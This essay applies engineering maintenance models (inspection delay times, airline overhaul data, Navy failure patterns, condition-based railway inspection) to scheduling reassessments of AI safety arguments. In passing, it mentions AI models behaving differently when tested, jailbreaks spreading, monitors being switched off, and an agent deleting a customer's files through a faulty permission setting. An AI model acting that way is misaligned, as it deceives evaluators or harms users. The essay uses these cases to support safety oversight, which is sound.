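Many workplaces don't keep even these records. In *A data deficiency based parameter estimating problem and case study*, Christer, Lee and Wang had to estimate delay times at a factory from failures alone, because the factory had no adequate records of inspection findings. They report that this made the estimates of different parameters depend on one another. If the time until a defect appears and the time from defect to failure are both exponential, a part that averages 500 days for the first and 50 for the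 second produces the same pattern of failure times as a part that averages 50 and then 500. Inspection would be far more useful for the part with 500 days of warning, but nobody could tell the two apart from failure dates alone.

### Asking the technicians

When records are missing, engineers estimate the delay time by asking the technicians who do the repairs. After a breakdown, they ask how long ago an inspection could first have found the defect. When an inspection finds a defect, they ask the same question, also ask how much longer the repair could have waited, and add the two answers together.

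The questions can mislead even if every answer is accurate. Breakdowns between inspections come disproportionately from defects with short delay times, because slower ones last until somebody finds them. Inspections are biased toward long delay times, since a defect that lasts for months is more likely to be present on inspection day than one that lasts for a week. Redmond (1997), in *Delay Time Analysis in Maintenance*, calculates the effect for an average delay time of 5 and an inspection interval of 10, in the same units. The average is about 2.4 for defects that cause breakdowns and more than 8 for those that inspections find. Combining the answers gives the right average only if the sample contains both groups in their true proportions, which here are about 57% breakdowns and 43% defects found at inspection.

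The answers also contain ordinary errors of judgment. Christer, Wang and Sharp (1998), in *A case study of modelling preventive maintenance of a production plant*, surveyed staff at a copper works where an earlier study had used the plant's records. The survey estimates were biased, and the researchers had to develop a correction before the model fitted well.

Wang found that experts struggled with the questions until somebody worked through an example with them, even though his team avoided the term "delay time". He recommends interviewing three to five experts individually, with an analyst present. He also describes a newer method in which experts estimate only things they have seen for themselves, such as the usual number of failures between inspections, the number of defects an inspection finds, and how often an interval passes without any defect. The analyst, rather than the experts,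 then works out which delay times would produce those numbers and updates the result as records accumulate.

### What a failure costs, and what inspectors miss

Wang warns that the recommended interval is sensitive to the cost of a failure. Hospital staff could easily estimate the cost of an inspection or a repair, but they found the cost of a failure extremely hard to estimate, because a pump that stops when a patient needs it can cause damage that far exceeds the pump's value.

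The approximation with evenly arriving defects shows how much the best inspection interval depends on the cost of a failure. For the volumetric pump, the best interval is about 25 days at £2,000 per failure, close to Wang's 30. It is 39 days at £1,000 and 12 days at £8,000. If one failure in a hundred seriously harms a patient, and the hospital values this harm at £1 million, the average cost of a failure rises from £2,000 to £12,000 and the hospital should inspect every nine days. If a failure cost less than about £200, the hospital should not inspect the transducers at all. Some delay-time models cap the probability of a failure instead of putting a price on it.

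Wang also warns about the model's assumption that inspections find every defect present. He calls this perhaps its most restrictive assumption and writes that the case studies did not support it. A missed defect may cause a failure before the next inspection. If each monthly inspection had a 50% chance of finding a defective transducer, the share of defects that become failures would rise from 22% to about 45%.

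The detection probability is hard to measure. In the pump study, allowing for missed defects improved the fit for only one of three parts, the door pads of the peristaltic pumps. The estimated detection probability for the pads was 17%, but Wang cautions against taking it seriously because the records contained only four door-pad breakdowns. For a large press at the copper works, the estimate was 90%, but its standard error was more than three times the estimate, so the plant's data are almost no help in working out how many defects its inspectors missed.

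About 55% of the press's defects appeared to have a delay time of zero, meaning that they caused a failure with no warning, so no inspection schedule could have caught them. That estimate is uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way. Weekly inspections still helped, and the company's own study found that downtime fell from 7.8% to 5.8% after they began.

### Defects and delay times in an AI safety argument

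The delay-time model can describe an AI safety argument only by analogy, and the analogy depends on what counts as a failure. In Wang's thesis, a defect becomes a failure when the organization considers immediate repair essential. For an AI system, a failure could be a harm that the safety argument ruled out, such as an attack carried out with the model's help. A defect would be a condition that makes the argument false before any such harm occurs, and that a reassessment could find. It might be a jailbreak that has begun to circulate, a monitor that somebody switched off, or a dangerous capability that the developer believed the model lacked. The delay time would run from when a reassessment could first find the defect until the harm occurs.

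The shutdown-valve model treated a false safety argument as the failure itself, with expected losses building up from the first day. That assumption suits a misuse filter under constant attack. The delay-time model fits better when harm takes time to develop, as when a criminal needs months to turn a model's answers into a working weapon.

As with the exhaust bracket, the delay time depends on how good the inspection is. Better tests may find a dangerous capability months earlier, which lengthens the delay time even if the model and its users stay the same.

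In the simulated jailbreak case described earlier, risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, which is close to a delay time. Suppose harm follows a jailbreak after three months, every reassessment finds any jailbreak in circulation, and the developer fixes it immediately. These assumptions are invented and generous. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that would still lead to harm if the delay were always three months, and the share if delays averaged three months but followed an exponential distribution like the one for the pumps.

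| Interval between reassessments | Delay always three months | Delay averages three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 15% |
| 3 months | 0% | 37% |
| 6 months | 50% | 57% |
| 12 months | 75% | 75% |

If some attackers work faster than others, more than a third of jailbreaks could lead to harm under quarterly reassessments. A developer that assumed every jailbreak takes three months to lead to harm would think that schedule was completely safe.

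Some AI defects, like many defects in the copper press, would give no warning. An AI agent with a faulty permission setting might delete a customer's files the first time it runs. Periodic reassessment, however frequent, cannot prevent such a failure. The developer would have to find the fault before release or block the action as it happens.

### What incident records could supply

An incident record is mostly a list of failures. It can show how often common and visible harms occur, but the other quantities in the model are harder to obtain.

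Estimating the defect rate requires counting the defects that reassessments found before they caused incidents, as well as the incidents themselves. Developers would need to log every reassessment, including those that found nothing, because clean results help to date the defects that appear later. Unless developers publish these logs, outsiders will have little data beyond the incidents, just as Christer, Lee and Wang had little beyond failure records for the factory they studied.

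AI developers have one advantage over the hospital in estimating delay times. A technician can only guess when a transducer first showed signs of wear, but a developer that keeps old versions of its model can run a new test on each of them. If a test exposes the fault behind an incident, the developer can find the earliest version that fails it and so learn how long ago an inspection could have found the defect. This method works only for faults in the model itself. For a jailbreak, the developer would also need to know when people began to share it.

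If a developer fixes a defect before it causes an incident, nobody can observe how much later the incident would have happened. A database of incidents leaves these cases out, so it contains mainly short delay times, like Redmond's sample of breakdowns. Short service lives make this worse, because a model used for only six months cannot have an incident on record that took a year to develop.

Incident records will not provide the detection probability either, because they omit defects that no test has found and that have not yet done harm. A developer could estimate it by planting known faults and counting how many its evaluators find, though planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. The cost of a failure is at least as hard to estimate as it was for the hospital.

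Another problem is that rare harms produce small samples. Fischer (2023), in *A Comparison Between a Frequentist, Bayesian and Imprecise Bayesian Approach*, simulated a pump whose cheapest inspection interval was 50 days. He assumed the owner already knew how often defects arose and had to learn only how quickly they led to failure. He represented this uncertainty with four prior distributions, each compatible with what the owner knew.

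| Failure times on record | Range of best intervals |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55 days to never inspecting |
| 5 | 55 to 115 days |
| 20 | 51 to 60 days |
| 1,000 | 50 days |

With two recorded failures, the four starting points led to schedules ranging from an inspection every eight weeks to no inspections. An AI developer with two serious incidents would know less than this pump owner, because it would also be unsure how often defects arise.

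Combining incidents from several generations of AI models would give a larger sample, but the basic delay-time model assumes that defects keep arising at the same rate and with the same delay times. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) points out that most versions also assume a repair makes the system as good as new. Even the pumps did not fully satisfy these assumptions. When Baker and Wang relaxed them in *Developing and testing the delay-time model* (1993), some changes improved the fit for particular parts. The estimates in Wang's thesis imply that a new battery in a ten-year-old pump has about twice the hazard rate of one in a new pump.

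Engineers can model a defect rate that changes over time, as *A delay-time model for repairable machinery* (1997) does for medical equipment, but they still need enough records to estimate the change. With a new AI model, the delay times and the detection probability may change too.

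## Airline overhauls: when age does not predict failure

The batteries in the hospital's pumps became more likely to develop a defect as they aged. Until the 1960s, American airlines assumed the same of nearly every part of an airplane, so they gave each part an overhaul age, counted in flying hours. When a part reached that age, mechanics removed it, took it apart, replaced whatever had worn and returned it to service. If a part kept failing, the obvious remedy was to overhaul it sooner.

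In 1961, a task force of airline representatives and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, reported that limiting the time between overhauls often did nothing to improve reliability. In Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, Tim Allen, a Navy maintenance analyst, quotes the task force's conclusion that "reliability and overhaul time control are not necessarily directly associated topics."

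Airlines and manufacturers then began to ask, for each part, whether a scheduled task would prevent any failures. They wrote the first common procedure for this in 1968, for the Boeing 747, and revised it two years later for the next generation of wide-body jets. The first maintenance program for the Douglas DC-8, which entered service in 1959, set overhaul ages for 339 items, compared with seven in the program for the larger DC-10, which followed in 1971.

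According to AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47*, the US Department of Defense commissioned United Airlines in 1974 to describe how the airline industry planned its maintenance. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978) gave the method its name. Planners who use it choose tasks for each part based on how it fails and what the failure would cause, and they schedule nothing if no task would help.

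### Six patterns of failure

United plotted the hazard rates of its parts against their age and found six patterns. The table shows the percentage of item types that followed each pattern, along with the corresponding figures from a 1973 study of aircraft by Broberg and two later studies by the US Navy.

| Hazard rate as the item ages | United | Broberg, 1973 | Navy surface ships, 1982 | Navy submarines, 2001 |
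|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. High when new, then steady, then rising at a wear-out age | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B. Steady, then rising at a wear-out age | 2 | 1 | 17 | 10 |
| C. Rising slowly throughout | 5 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| D. Low when new, then soon steady | 7 | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| E. Steady throughout | 14 | 15 | 42 | 56 |
| F. High when new, then steady | 68 | 66 | 29 | 6 |
| Total with no rise in later life (D, E and F) | 89 | 92 | 77 | 71 |

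Engineers call pattern A the bathtub curve, and many had assumed it described most equipment. At United, it fitted 4% of items. Only 6% had an identifiable wear-out age, and another 5% deteriorated slowly without one. These two groups make up the 11% that an age limit might have helped.

The percentages count types of item, so a reading lamp counts as much as an engine. They are also of little use for judging the airframe, because the patterns mainly describe nonstructural parts, and metal weakens under repeated stress.

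### Why an age limit can fail or do harm

If a part has a constant hazard rate L, the chance that it fails during the next s hours is 1 − e^(−Ls), regardless of its age. A part with 9,000 hours of use is as likely to survive the next flight as a new one, so overhauling it costs money without reducing the chance of failure.

An overhaul does harm if the part fails most often when new, because it restarts the risky early period. Suppose that 5 parts in 100 fail during the first 100 hours after an overhaul, for example because of faulty assembly, and that 1 in 100 fails in every 1,000 hours after that. If mechanics overhaul 100 such parts every 10,000 hours, about 15 fail in each interval, or 1.5 per 1,000 hours. If they overhaul them every 2,000 hours, about 7 fail in each interval, or 3.5 per 1,000 hours. Responding to these failures with more frequent overhauls would increase the failure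 rate further.

The Whole Building Design Guide quotes Nowlan and Heap's conclusion that a policy based only on a maximum age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", whatever that maximum is.

Design faults also cause early failures, and these stop once engineers have corrected the design. A NASA paper, *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, shows that after engineers have removed all N correctable faults from a system, its average failure rate since the start keeps falling as N/t, where t is the time in service. With ten faults, all removed within 100 hours, the average is 0.1 failures an hour at 100 hours and 0.01 at 1,000 hours, even though the system has not improved in between.

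### What the Navy found

The submarine study covered 52 types of component, from the ship's whistle to the torpedo tubes. Most had no wear-out age, as on the airplanes and surface ships. The share with early-life failure (patterns A and F) varied more, at 72% of items at United, 32% on the surface ships and 8% on the submarines.

Part of this gap arises because the submarine database starts only at the end of the Navy's long pre-service trials, so many early failures are not recorded. Allen also points to the mix of equipment, since most of his sample was mechanical and electrical parts are more prone to sudden early failure. Corrosion at sea is one explanation for the higher share of surface-ship parts with a wear-out age.

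The shares also depend on how the analyst measures age. Allen describes a desurger, a device that evens out pressure, whose rubber bladder began to fail much more often at 133 months. When analysts reset the desurger's age after both planned overhauls and certain unplanned repairs, the sudden rise was visible and they put the device in pattern B. When they reset its age only after planned overhauls, repaired units stayed in the older age groups and made those groups look more reliable. The rise then looked gradual, so they put the device in pattern C. Most of the submarine analyses used the second method.

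Allen explains that a component counted as pattern C only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age accounted for at least a tenth of the variation. At exactly that slope, a failure rate of 10% a year would take 33 years to reach 20%. Some components in the steady group, which were classed as having no relationship with age, may therefore have been aging slowly.

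A more basic difficulty is that regular overhauls prevent anyone from observing how older parts fail. If mechanics always overhaul a pump at five years, nobody learns how it behaves at eight. The Navy removed many overhauls from its plans after the study, but Allen calls the result "cost avoidance" because failure rates could still rise at ages nobody has observed. On Trident submarines, crews had to replace the hydraulic cylinders of the torpedo tubes every 160 months. The records showed no link between the cylinders' age and failure, and existing pressure and timing tests could detect deterioration early enough for a repair. An engineer dropped the replacement rule, avoiding $2.3 million in costs.

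United's 89% is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of equipment. An analyst who applied the airline's figures to submarines would have expected early-life failure in nine times as many components as the Navy found. In all four studies, though, most items had no wear-out age in the records, which is reason enough to require evidence before setting an age limit.

### Inspecting during the warning period

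Airlines replaced most overhauls with inspections for potential failures, which are measurable signs that a part is going to fail, such as metal particles in engine oil. A functional failure occurs when the part no longer does its job. The time between the two is called the P-F interval, which is the same as the delay time.

Reliabilityweb's *RCM On-Condition Task Interval Determination* gives the usual rule, which is to inspect at half the P-F interval. If a bearing becomes noisy 12 weeks before it seizes, technicians check it every six weeks. Even if the noise starts just after a visit, the next one leaves six weeks to obtain and fit a new bearing. If technicians miss the noise on that visit, they have another chance to detect it before the bearing seizes. If each visit independently has an 80% chance of detecting the noise, two visits detect it 96% of the time, though the second may leave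 little time for a repair.

The half-interval rule does not depend on how often the part fails. According to Maintenance World, a trade website, the average time between failures is unimportant when setting the inspection interval. A bearing that fails once in 20 years needs checking as often as one that fails every year, if both give 12 weeks' warning. This makes sense if a failure could kill someone. If it only stops a conveyor belt, letting the bearing fail may be cheaper, but the rule cannot be used to work this out because it does not include costs.

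The main objection is that the warning period varies randomly, as it did for the pumps, so planners work from an average, as Maintenance World notes. Suppose the bearings' warning periods average 12 weeks but follow an exponential distribution. Even if inspectors visited every six weeks and never missed a noisy bearing, about 21% of the bearings would seize before the next visit. None would if every warning lasted between nine and 15 weeks. The rule is safe only when the P-F interval is reasonably consistent. Reliabilityweb's article states this condition, but planners can easily overlook it when they have only an average.

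For the hospital's pumps, the rule gives about 28 days for the pressure transducer and 54 for the battery, while Wang calculated 30 and 70 days from costs. The close match for the transducer is partly luck, because the rule doesn't take the cost of a failure into account.

### Choosing the task

Nowlan and Heap reduce scheduled maintenance to four tasks. Mechanics can inspect a part for signs of coming failure, rework it before a set age, discard it before a set age, or test it for a failure the crew would not have noticed. Planners choose among these tasks with a decision diagram that starts from the consequences of failure: whether the crew would notice it, whether it could endanger the airplane, and what it would cost.

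- **Monitor its condition** if the part gives a measurable warning that is long and consistent enough to act on. Planners consider this before age limits, because it lets each part stay in service until it shows signs of trouble.
- **Replace or rework it by age** if its failures come from wear, the hazard rate rises at an identifiable age, and most parts survive to that age. If 70% have already failed by then, the limit protects only the other 30%.
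- **Test for hidden failures** if the crew would not notice that the part had failed, as with a standby pump or a plant's shutdown valve.
- **Redesign it** if a failure could endanger people and no task lowers the risk enough.

Where a failure endangers nobody and any preventive maintenance would cost more than it saves, planners let the part fail and then repair it. Allen describes a more cautious rule for safety-related parts whose condition nobody can monitor. If the records show no link between age and failure, the Navy tends to lengthen the time between overhauls instead of ending them.

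### Does an AI safety argument wear out?

No published study appears to have plotted the failures of AI safety arguments against their age, so choosing a failure pattern is a matter of judgment. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not wear out, but a safety argument can still weaken with age if it depends on people or the outside world, as with the insurance underwriters who came to rely on their recommendation engine. Other arguments fail because someone changes the system, as when a provider replaced the language models that screened start-up pitches. The main score of Zara, the interviewing agent, also moved in steps instead of drifting.

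The two possibilities call for different schedules. In this invented example, a developer releases a new version every two months, and faults that make the safety argument false arise at a rate of 0.12 a year. In the first case, releases cause faults at a rate of 0.10 a year, and faults arise at random between releases at a rate of 0.02 a year. In the second case, the two rates are swapped. Every review finds any fault present, and the developer fixes it immediately. The table shows the expected number of days a year on which the argument is false and nobody knows.

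| Review schedule | Most faults arrive with a release | Most faults arise between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 22 days | 22 days |
| Six a year, midway between releases | 3.7 days | 3.7 days |
| Six a year, just before each release | 0.6 days | 3.0 days |

Moving the same six reviews to just before each release cuts the time faults stay hidden by more than 80% if most faults arrive with releases, but by less than 20% if most arise between releases. In the second case, the developer gains much more from adding reviews than from rescheduling them.

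An annual review suits an argument that weakens with age, provided it takes much longer than a year to weaken. The developer could also give the evidence an expiry date and review older arguments more often. If the hazard rate is constant, regular checks are still useful because a false argument is a hidden failure. But the developer gains nothing by discarding sound evidence and rebuilding the argument every year merely because it is old. Nowlan and Heap's findings are evidence against overhauls but not against inspections.

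If arguments mostly fail just after a release, an annual review will usually come too late. The developer should reassess before each release and watch the system closely for the first few weeks, since some faults appear only when large numbers of people start using it. Releasing the model to a small group first would, like the Navy's trials, let early failures happen where they do less harm. Frequent releases would also keep the system in its risky early period, like parts that mechanics overhaul every 2,000 hours. But a release, unlike an unnecessary overhaul, may repair a broken safeguard, so delaying it can also reduce safety.

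Reviewing a system at release depends on knowing when it has changed, and a change log can be incomplete, as Zara's may have been. A fixed review date limits how long an unrecorded change can go unexamined.

AI records may also exaggerate early-life failure if developers retire most models within a year or two, just as overhauls hide wear-out by removing parts before they age. Few safety arguments would then be in use long enough to show whether they decay, and a model that stayed in a hospital's software for five years would be older than almost any on record. When submarine parts are similarly old compared with those on record and their failure would threaten safety, Allen recommends examining their physical condition even though they have not yet failed. Similarly, the hospital's model should have a fixed review date even if younger models show no sign of wearing out.

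## Railway track: letting measurements set the next inspection

An airline mechanic who checks engine oil for metal particles arranges a repair if there are any and otherwise returns on the next scheduled date. Railway inspections can be timed more precisely because track worsens by measurable amounts. Passing trains gradually push the rails out of position, and a recording vehicle can measure the shift in millimeters. Readings of 5 mm and 13 mm may both be acceptable today, but 13 mm leaves less room for further movement. Under condition-based inspection, the railway would return sooner to the track with the higher reading.

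A model of deterioration also gives information about a specific system, whereas a hazard rate comes from a population of components and cannot be calculated for just one (Bouvard, 2008). An AI developer with one flagship model has no population of failures to study, but it can measure that model repeatedly.

### How track deteriorates

Railways correct the position of the rails by tamping, in which a machine lifts the track and packs the stones beneath it. Tamping is an imperfect repair that leaves the track somewhere between its earlier condition and its design position, so the renewal assumption does not hold.

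Engineers usually model the change in the deviation between repairs as a Wiener process. Over t months, the deviation changes by a normally distributed amount with mean μt and variance σ²t. The drift, μ, is the average worsening per month, and σ measures the random variation around it. The standard deviation of the change grows with the square root of time, so it doubles when the interval is four times as long. A Wiener process can fall as well as rise, which suits track because readings sometimes improve without repair. For damage that only accumulates, such as corrosion or a growing crack, engineers often use a gamma process instead, since its steps are never negative.

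### Choosing a repair limit and a date

The failure limit, L, is the deviation at which the track is no longer acceptable. Waiting for a reading of L would mean repairing too late, so the railway sets a lower repair limit, M. Raising M saves money by keeping track in use longer before repair, but it also lets more segments fail between inspections.

Huynh, Barros and colleagues (2011), in *A periodic inspection and replacement policy for systems*, choose M and the inspection interval together, because frequent inspections make a higher M safe. Let c be the cost of an inspection, R the cost of a planned repair, K the cost of a repair after failure, and d the loss rate while a failure stays hidden. The average cost per unit of time is then

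C = (cn + Rp + K(1 − p) + dw)/r

where n is the average number of inspections between repairs, p is the probability that a repair comes before failure, w is the average hidden time per repair, and r is the average time between repairs. A computer can search for the M and the interval that minimize C. In Hontelez and Wijnmalen (1993), *A model for determining condition-based maintenance policies for deteriorating multi-component systems*, the last known condition also determines when the next inspection takes place.

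If nobody can put a price on a failure, the railway can instead cap its probability. Suppose that L is 20 mm, μ is 0.5 mm a month, σ is 1.5 mm for one month, and the railway accepts a 1% chance that a segment will be over L at the next inspection. These numbers are invented. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the highest reading that allows a wait of t months is

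z(t) = L − μt − 2.33σ√t

| Wait until the next inspection | Highest acceptable reading |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.5 mm |
| 6 months | 8.5 mm |
| 9 months | 5.0 mm |
| 12 months | 1.9 mm |

A segment that measures 8 mm can go six months until its next inspection. If three months is the shortest practical interval, the repair limit is 12.5 mm, because a segment above that could not safely be left until the next inspection.

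The calculation covers only the last day of the interval, but a segment could cross the 20 mm limit in the fifth week and be back below it by the twelfth. For a segment that starts at 12.5 mm, the chance of crossing the limit at any time in three months is about 1.7%, compared with 1% for being over it on the last day. With a gamma process the two figures would be the same, because damage in that model never decreases.

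Castro and Landesa (2024), in *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times*, use a direct rule for systems with several defects, such as corrosion pits in a metal surface. If an inspection finds N defects and the largest has size w, the next interval is

T × kᴺ × (1 − w/M)

where T is the time to the first inspection and k is a number below 1. No interval may be shorter than the time needed to prepare an inspection. With T at 12 months and k at 0.8, one defect at 40% of the repair limit gives an interval of 5.8 months. Two more defects of the same size or smaller would shorten it to 3.7 months. In their model, each new defect also makes the existing ones grow faster, so counting defects gives information that the size of the largest does not. The model assumes perfect inspections.

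### Eighteen kilometers of track in Queensland

Truong-Ba, Rebello and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Multivariate Track Geometry Degradation Modelling and its use in Condition-Based Inspection*, applied the probability method to 18 km of commuter track in Queensland, Australia. A recording vehicle measured the track every 25 cm. It was due every three months, but the actual interval varied by up to a month either way. The researchers divided the line into 182 segments of about 100 m and kept the largest deviation in each. They used four measures: the vertical and horizontal deviations of the left and right rails.

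The operator has four limits for each measure. Depending on which one a reading exceeds, a crew must tamp the segment within three months, within a month, within a week or immediately. Truong-Ba and colleagues count a segment as failed when a reading exceeds the limit for immediate tamping.

The railway's maintenance records were incomplete. Work orders did not locate the tamping precisely enough, so the researchers assumed that a crew had tamped a segment whenever all its measures improved between two inspections. They identified 73 repairs this way. One work order from April 2020 records tamping on a segment whose measurements did not improve, perhaps because the order gave the wrong location or the tamping had not worked.

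Each segment had only a few readings, too few to estimate its drift and randomness reliably. The researchers therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that the parameters for different segments come from a common distribution, so data from the other 181 segments help to estimate each segment's parameters. The range of plausible drift values was less than a tenth as wide as when they fitted each segment separately.

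Drift was similar in almost all segments, but the size of the random movements differed greatly. Segment 42, which had the largest random movements, also deteriorated fastest. An average rate of wear would therefore have been a poor predictor of where problems would appear next.

The researchers tested the joint model's predictions on the last three inspections, which they had held back. They found that 88.9% of the readings fell within the model's 95% range and 5.3% fell above it. A model that treated the four measures as independent did worse, with 63.8% inside the range and 8% above. The researchers consider the joint model suitable for prediction, but with an accurate range, only about 2.5% of readings would have fallen above it. Unexpectedly bad readings were therefore about twice as common as predicted, and these matter most for a schedule based on the chance of failure.

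### What the readings saved

The policy starts from the risk in the existing plan. For each segment, Truong-Ba and colleagues calculated the chance that a reading just below the level that calls for tamping would reach the failure limit within three months. They then calculated how low a reading had to be for the chance of failure over a longer wait to be no higher. For this step they used only two measures per segment, taking the worse of the two rails, because this did not change the predicted failure times.

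| Next inspection in | Vertical deviation below | Horizontal deviation below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14 mm | 21 mm |
| 4 months | 11 mm | 18.5 mm |
| 5 months | 9 mm | 16.5 mm |
| 6 months | 6.5 mm | 14 mm |
| 7 months | 4.5 mm | 12 mm |
| 8 months | 3 mm | 10.5 mm |
| 9 months | 1 mm | 8.5 mm |

The inspection interval in a table row applies only if both measures are below that row's limits. For example, a segment with a vertical deviation of 8 mm and a horizontal deviation of 15 mm can wait five months.

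If drift is negligible, the distance from each limit to the failure limit must grow with the square root of the inspection interval to keep the risk constant. The vertical limits fit this pattern to within half a millimeter if the failure limit is about 18 mm above the three-month limit.

The researchers simulated ten years of operation 2,000 times under each plan. Inspecting every three months takes 40 inspections in ten years, and the condition-based plan needed two or three fewer, a reduction of 5% to 8%. The numbers of repairs and failures were the same under both plans. The saving is modest for so much modeling, although it might be larger on track that responds better to tamping. On this track, deviations were often still high after a repair, so a recent repair did not justify a long wait before the next inspection.

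The simulated track followed the same kind of model that had produced the schedule, so the equal failure counts do not show that real track would behave as predicted. The plan also never schedules inspections less than three months apart, and it sets each segment's allowed risk at its current level, so an erratic segment keeps its higher chance of failure. The study therefore tests only whether the railway could drop some inspections without adding to the current risk. The researchers had no cost data with which to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

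### One bad segment among 182

The recording vehicle covers the whole line in one run, so the segment that needs attention soonest sets the date for all of them. If each segment independently has a 99% chance of being good enough to wait four months, the chance that all 182 can wait is 0.99¹⁸², or only 16%. For the line to have an even chance of waiting, each segment would need a 99.6% chance. Neighboring segments share traffic and weather, so their condition is probably related and the calculation is too pessimistic, but it shows why the three-month interval remained the most common choice in the simulation.

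An AI system may similarly have several risk areas, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. If a developer reassesses them all together, the date depends on the area closest to its limit. If there are five independent areas and each has an 80% chance of being able to wait, the chance that all five can wait is only about 33%.

A developer can test some areas more often than others, because many tests of hacking ability have nothing to do with biology. A railway lacks this option because its recording vehicle must travel over the good track to reach the bad. If the $2 million reassessment in the earlier invented example consists of five tests costing $400,000 each, repeating them all each quarter would cost $8 million a year. Testing one fast-moving area each quarter and the other four once a year would cost $3.2 million. Separate dates save less if every test needs the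 same preparation, which is why Hontelez and Wijnmalen include the savings from combining inspections in their calculation.

Separate dates are also less useful if the risk areas change together. On the Queensland track, the vertical deviations of the left and right rails had a correlation of about 0.8. Models that ignored such correlations predicted too early a date for the first measure to reach its limit, because they counted nearly the same risk twice. A new AI model that is better at programming, planning and using tools could move closer to the limit in several areas at once. The developer would then need to test all of them at release, whatever dates it had set.

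### When measuring is better than a fixed schedule

Condition-based maintenance leaves good track in service and finds track that has deteriorated unusually fast. But the measurements cost money, and their value depends on how well they predict failure.

de Jonge, Teunter and Tinga (2017), in *The influence of practical factors on the benefits of condition-based maintenance*, reviewed comparisons of the two approaches and ran their own numerical investigation. They report that the advantage depends strongly on how the equipment deteriorates, how severe failures are, how accurate the measurements are, how much the level at which failure occurs varies, and how long it takes to set up a repair.

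The invented track example shows roughly how much the last three factors can matter. Suppose tamping returns every segment to 3 mm. A railway that never measured its track could keep the chance of being over the failure limit at 1% by repairing every 10.9 months. A railway that inspected every three months could wait for a reading of 12.5 mm, which a segment reaches after 18.9 months at the average rate of wear. In the table, measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 mm, the uncertain failure limit averages 20 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm, and a repair takes two months to arrange.

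| Situation | Repair limit | Months between repairs, using measurements | Months between repairs, fixed schedule | Gain from measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact readings, known limit, immediate repair | 12.5 mm | 18.9 | 10.9 | 73% |
| Noisy readings | 10.9 mm | 15.7 | 10.9 | 44% |
| Repair takes two months to arrange | 9.7 mm | 15.4 | 10.9 | 41% |
| Uncertain failure limit | 7.4 mm | 8.8 | 7.4 | 19% |

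These are rough calculations, not simulation results. They leave out the wait until an inspection finds that a segment has passed the repair limit. Including that wait would lengthen the intervals in the measurement column. They also leave out repairs triggered by falsely high readings, so the true gain with noisy readings would be smaller.

Uncertainty about the failure limit matters most in this example. It shortens the fixed schedule. It also removes most of the benefit of measuring, because an exact reading is of little use to a railway that does not know how much deviation is dangerous. With four inspections a year, measuring pays only if an inspection costs less than about 12% of the cost of a repair when the limit is known, or about 6% when it is uncertain.

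A fixed schedule avoids the two-month delay because the railway can book the crew in advance. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities*, which uses data from wind farms, considers owners who can repair a machine only on planned visits or when another machine's failure brings a crew to the site. The best policy for these owners depends on both the machine's condition and the time left until the next planned visit. If a cheaper planned visit is a week away, the owner may do better to wait.

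Poor repairs also reduce the benefit. In Soltani (2018), *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories*, each cheap, partial repair improves the machine but makes it deteriorate faster afterward. Inspections scheduled using its old rate of wear would come too late. An AI developer that patches a safeguard could make a similar mistake by assuming the patched version will resist new attacks for as long as the original did.

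### A measurement that tracks the danger

Condition-based scheduling needs a measurement that rises as failure approaches. Track geometry meets this requirement for hazards from misplaced rails, but measuring it will not reveal cracks inside a rail. Railways look for those cracks with other equipment, such as ultrasound.

Huynh and colleagues include sudden shocks in their model that can cause failure at any level of deterioration. These shocks become more frequent once deterioration passes a certain level, so measuring it still gives some warning. If shocks were unrelated to the measured condition, good readings would be no reason to expect fewer of them. The AI agent with a faulty permission setting is like this unrelated case, because a test of dangerous capabilities would not reveal the fault.

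For AI, a capability score is useful for scheduling only if it rises with the ability to cause harm. Scores on a test of textbook biology questions may reach their maximum long before a model can help someone make a weapon, and would then stay flat while the danger grew. Errors from weak prompting are worse than the random noise in the track example, because they always make the model look less capable than it is. Unlike a rail, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

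The developer must also know what score is dangerous. The Queensland operator took its limits from maintenance standards, but no comparable record links scores on AI tests to catastrophes. Like the railway's repair limit, alert thresholds for AI capabilities and drift alarms on deployed models depend on someone choosing a level at which to act. If the dangerous level could plausibly be half or twice the chosen one, more precise testing will not settle when to reassess.

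De Jonge and Scarf note that the quality of condition data may not justify a detailed model of deterioration. An AI developer in this position can still use its measurements to schedule reassessments, but it needs to know more to postpone one than to bring one forward. A sharp rise in a capability score is a good reason to reassess sooner, even if nobody knows exactly what level of capability is dangerous, whereas a low score justifies waiting longer only if the test would have detected the danger and the developer knows how far the system is from that level.

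## Alaska Airlines Flight 261: extending intervals without evidence

Alaska Airlines measured wear in a part that its MD-80 jets could not fly without. The airline's plan, unlike the condition-based plan for the Queensland track, did not schedule the next inspection sooner after a bad reading. On January 31, 2000, the part failed on Flight 261 from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, and the airplane crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board.

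The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) that the part had worn out because mechanics had not lubricated it properly. The airline had also lengthened the intervals between lubrications and between wear checks, with the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the NTSB found that both extensions contributed to the crash.

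### The jackscrew and its nut

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the top of an MD-80's tail, and pilots tilt it to keep the airplane balanced. A motor tilts it by turning a long steel screw, the jackscrew, through a nut attached to the tail fin. The nut is made of a softer metal, aluminum bronze, so that it wears instead of the screw. If the nut's threads wear away, nothing else holds the front of the stabilizer in place.

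Grease slows this wear. A properly greased nut loses about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours. In laboratory tests for the NTSB, dry samples wore up to ten times as fast as greased ones.

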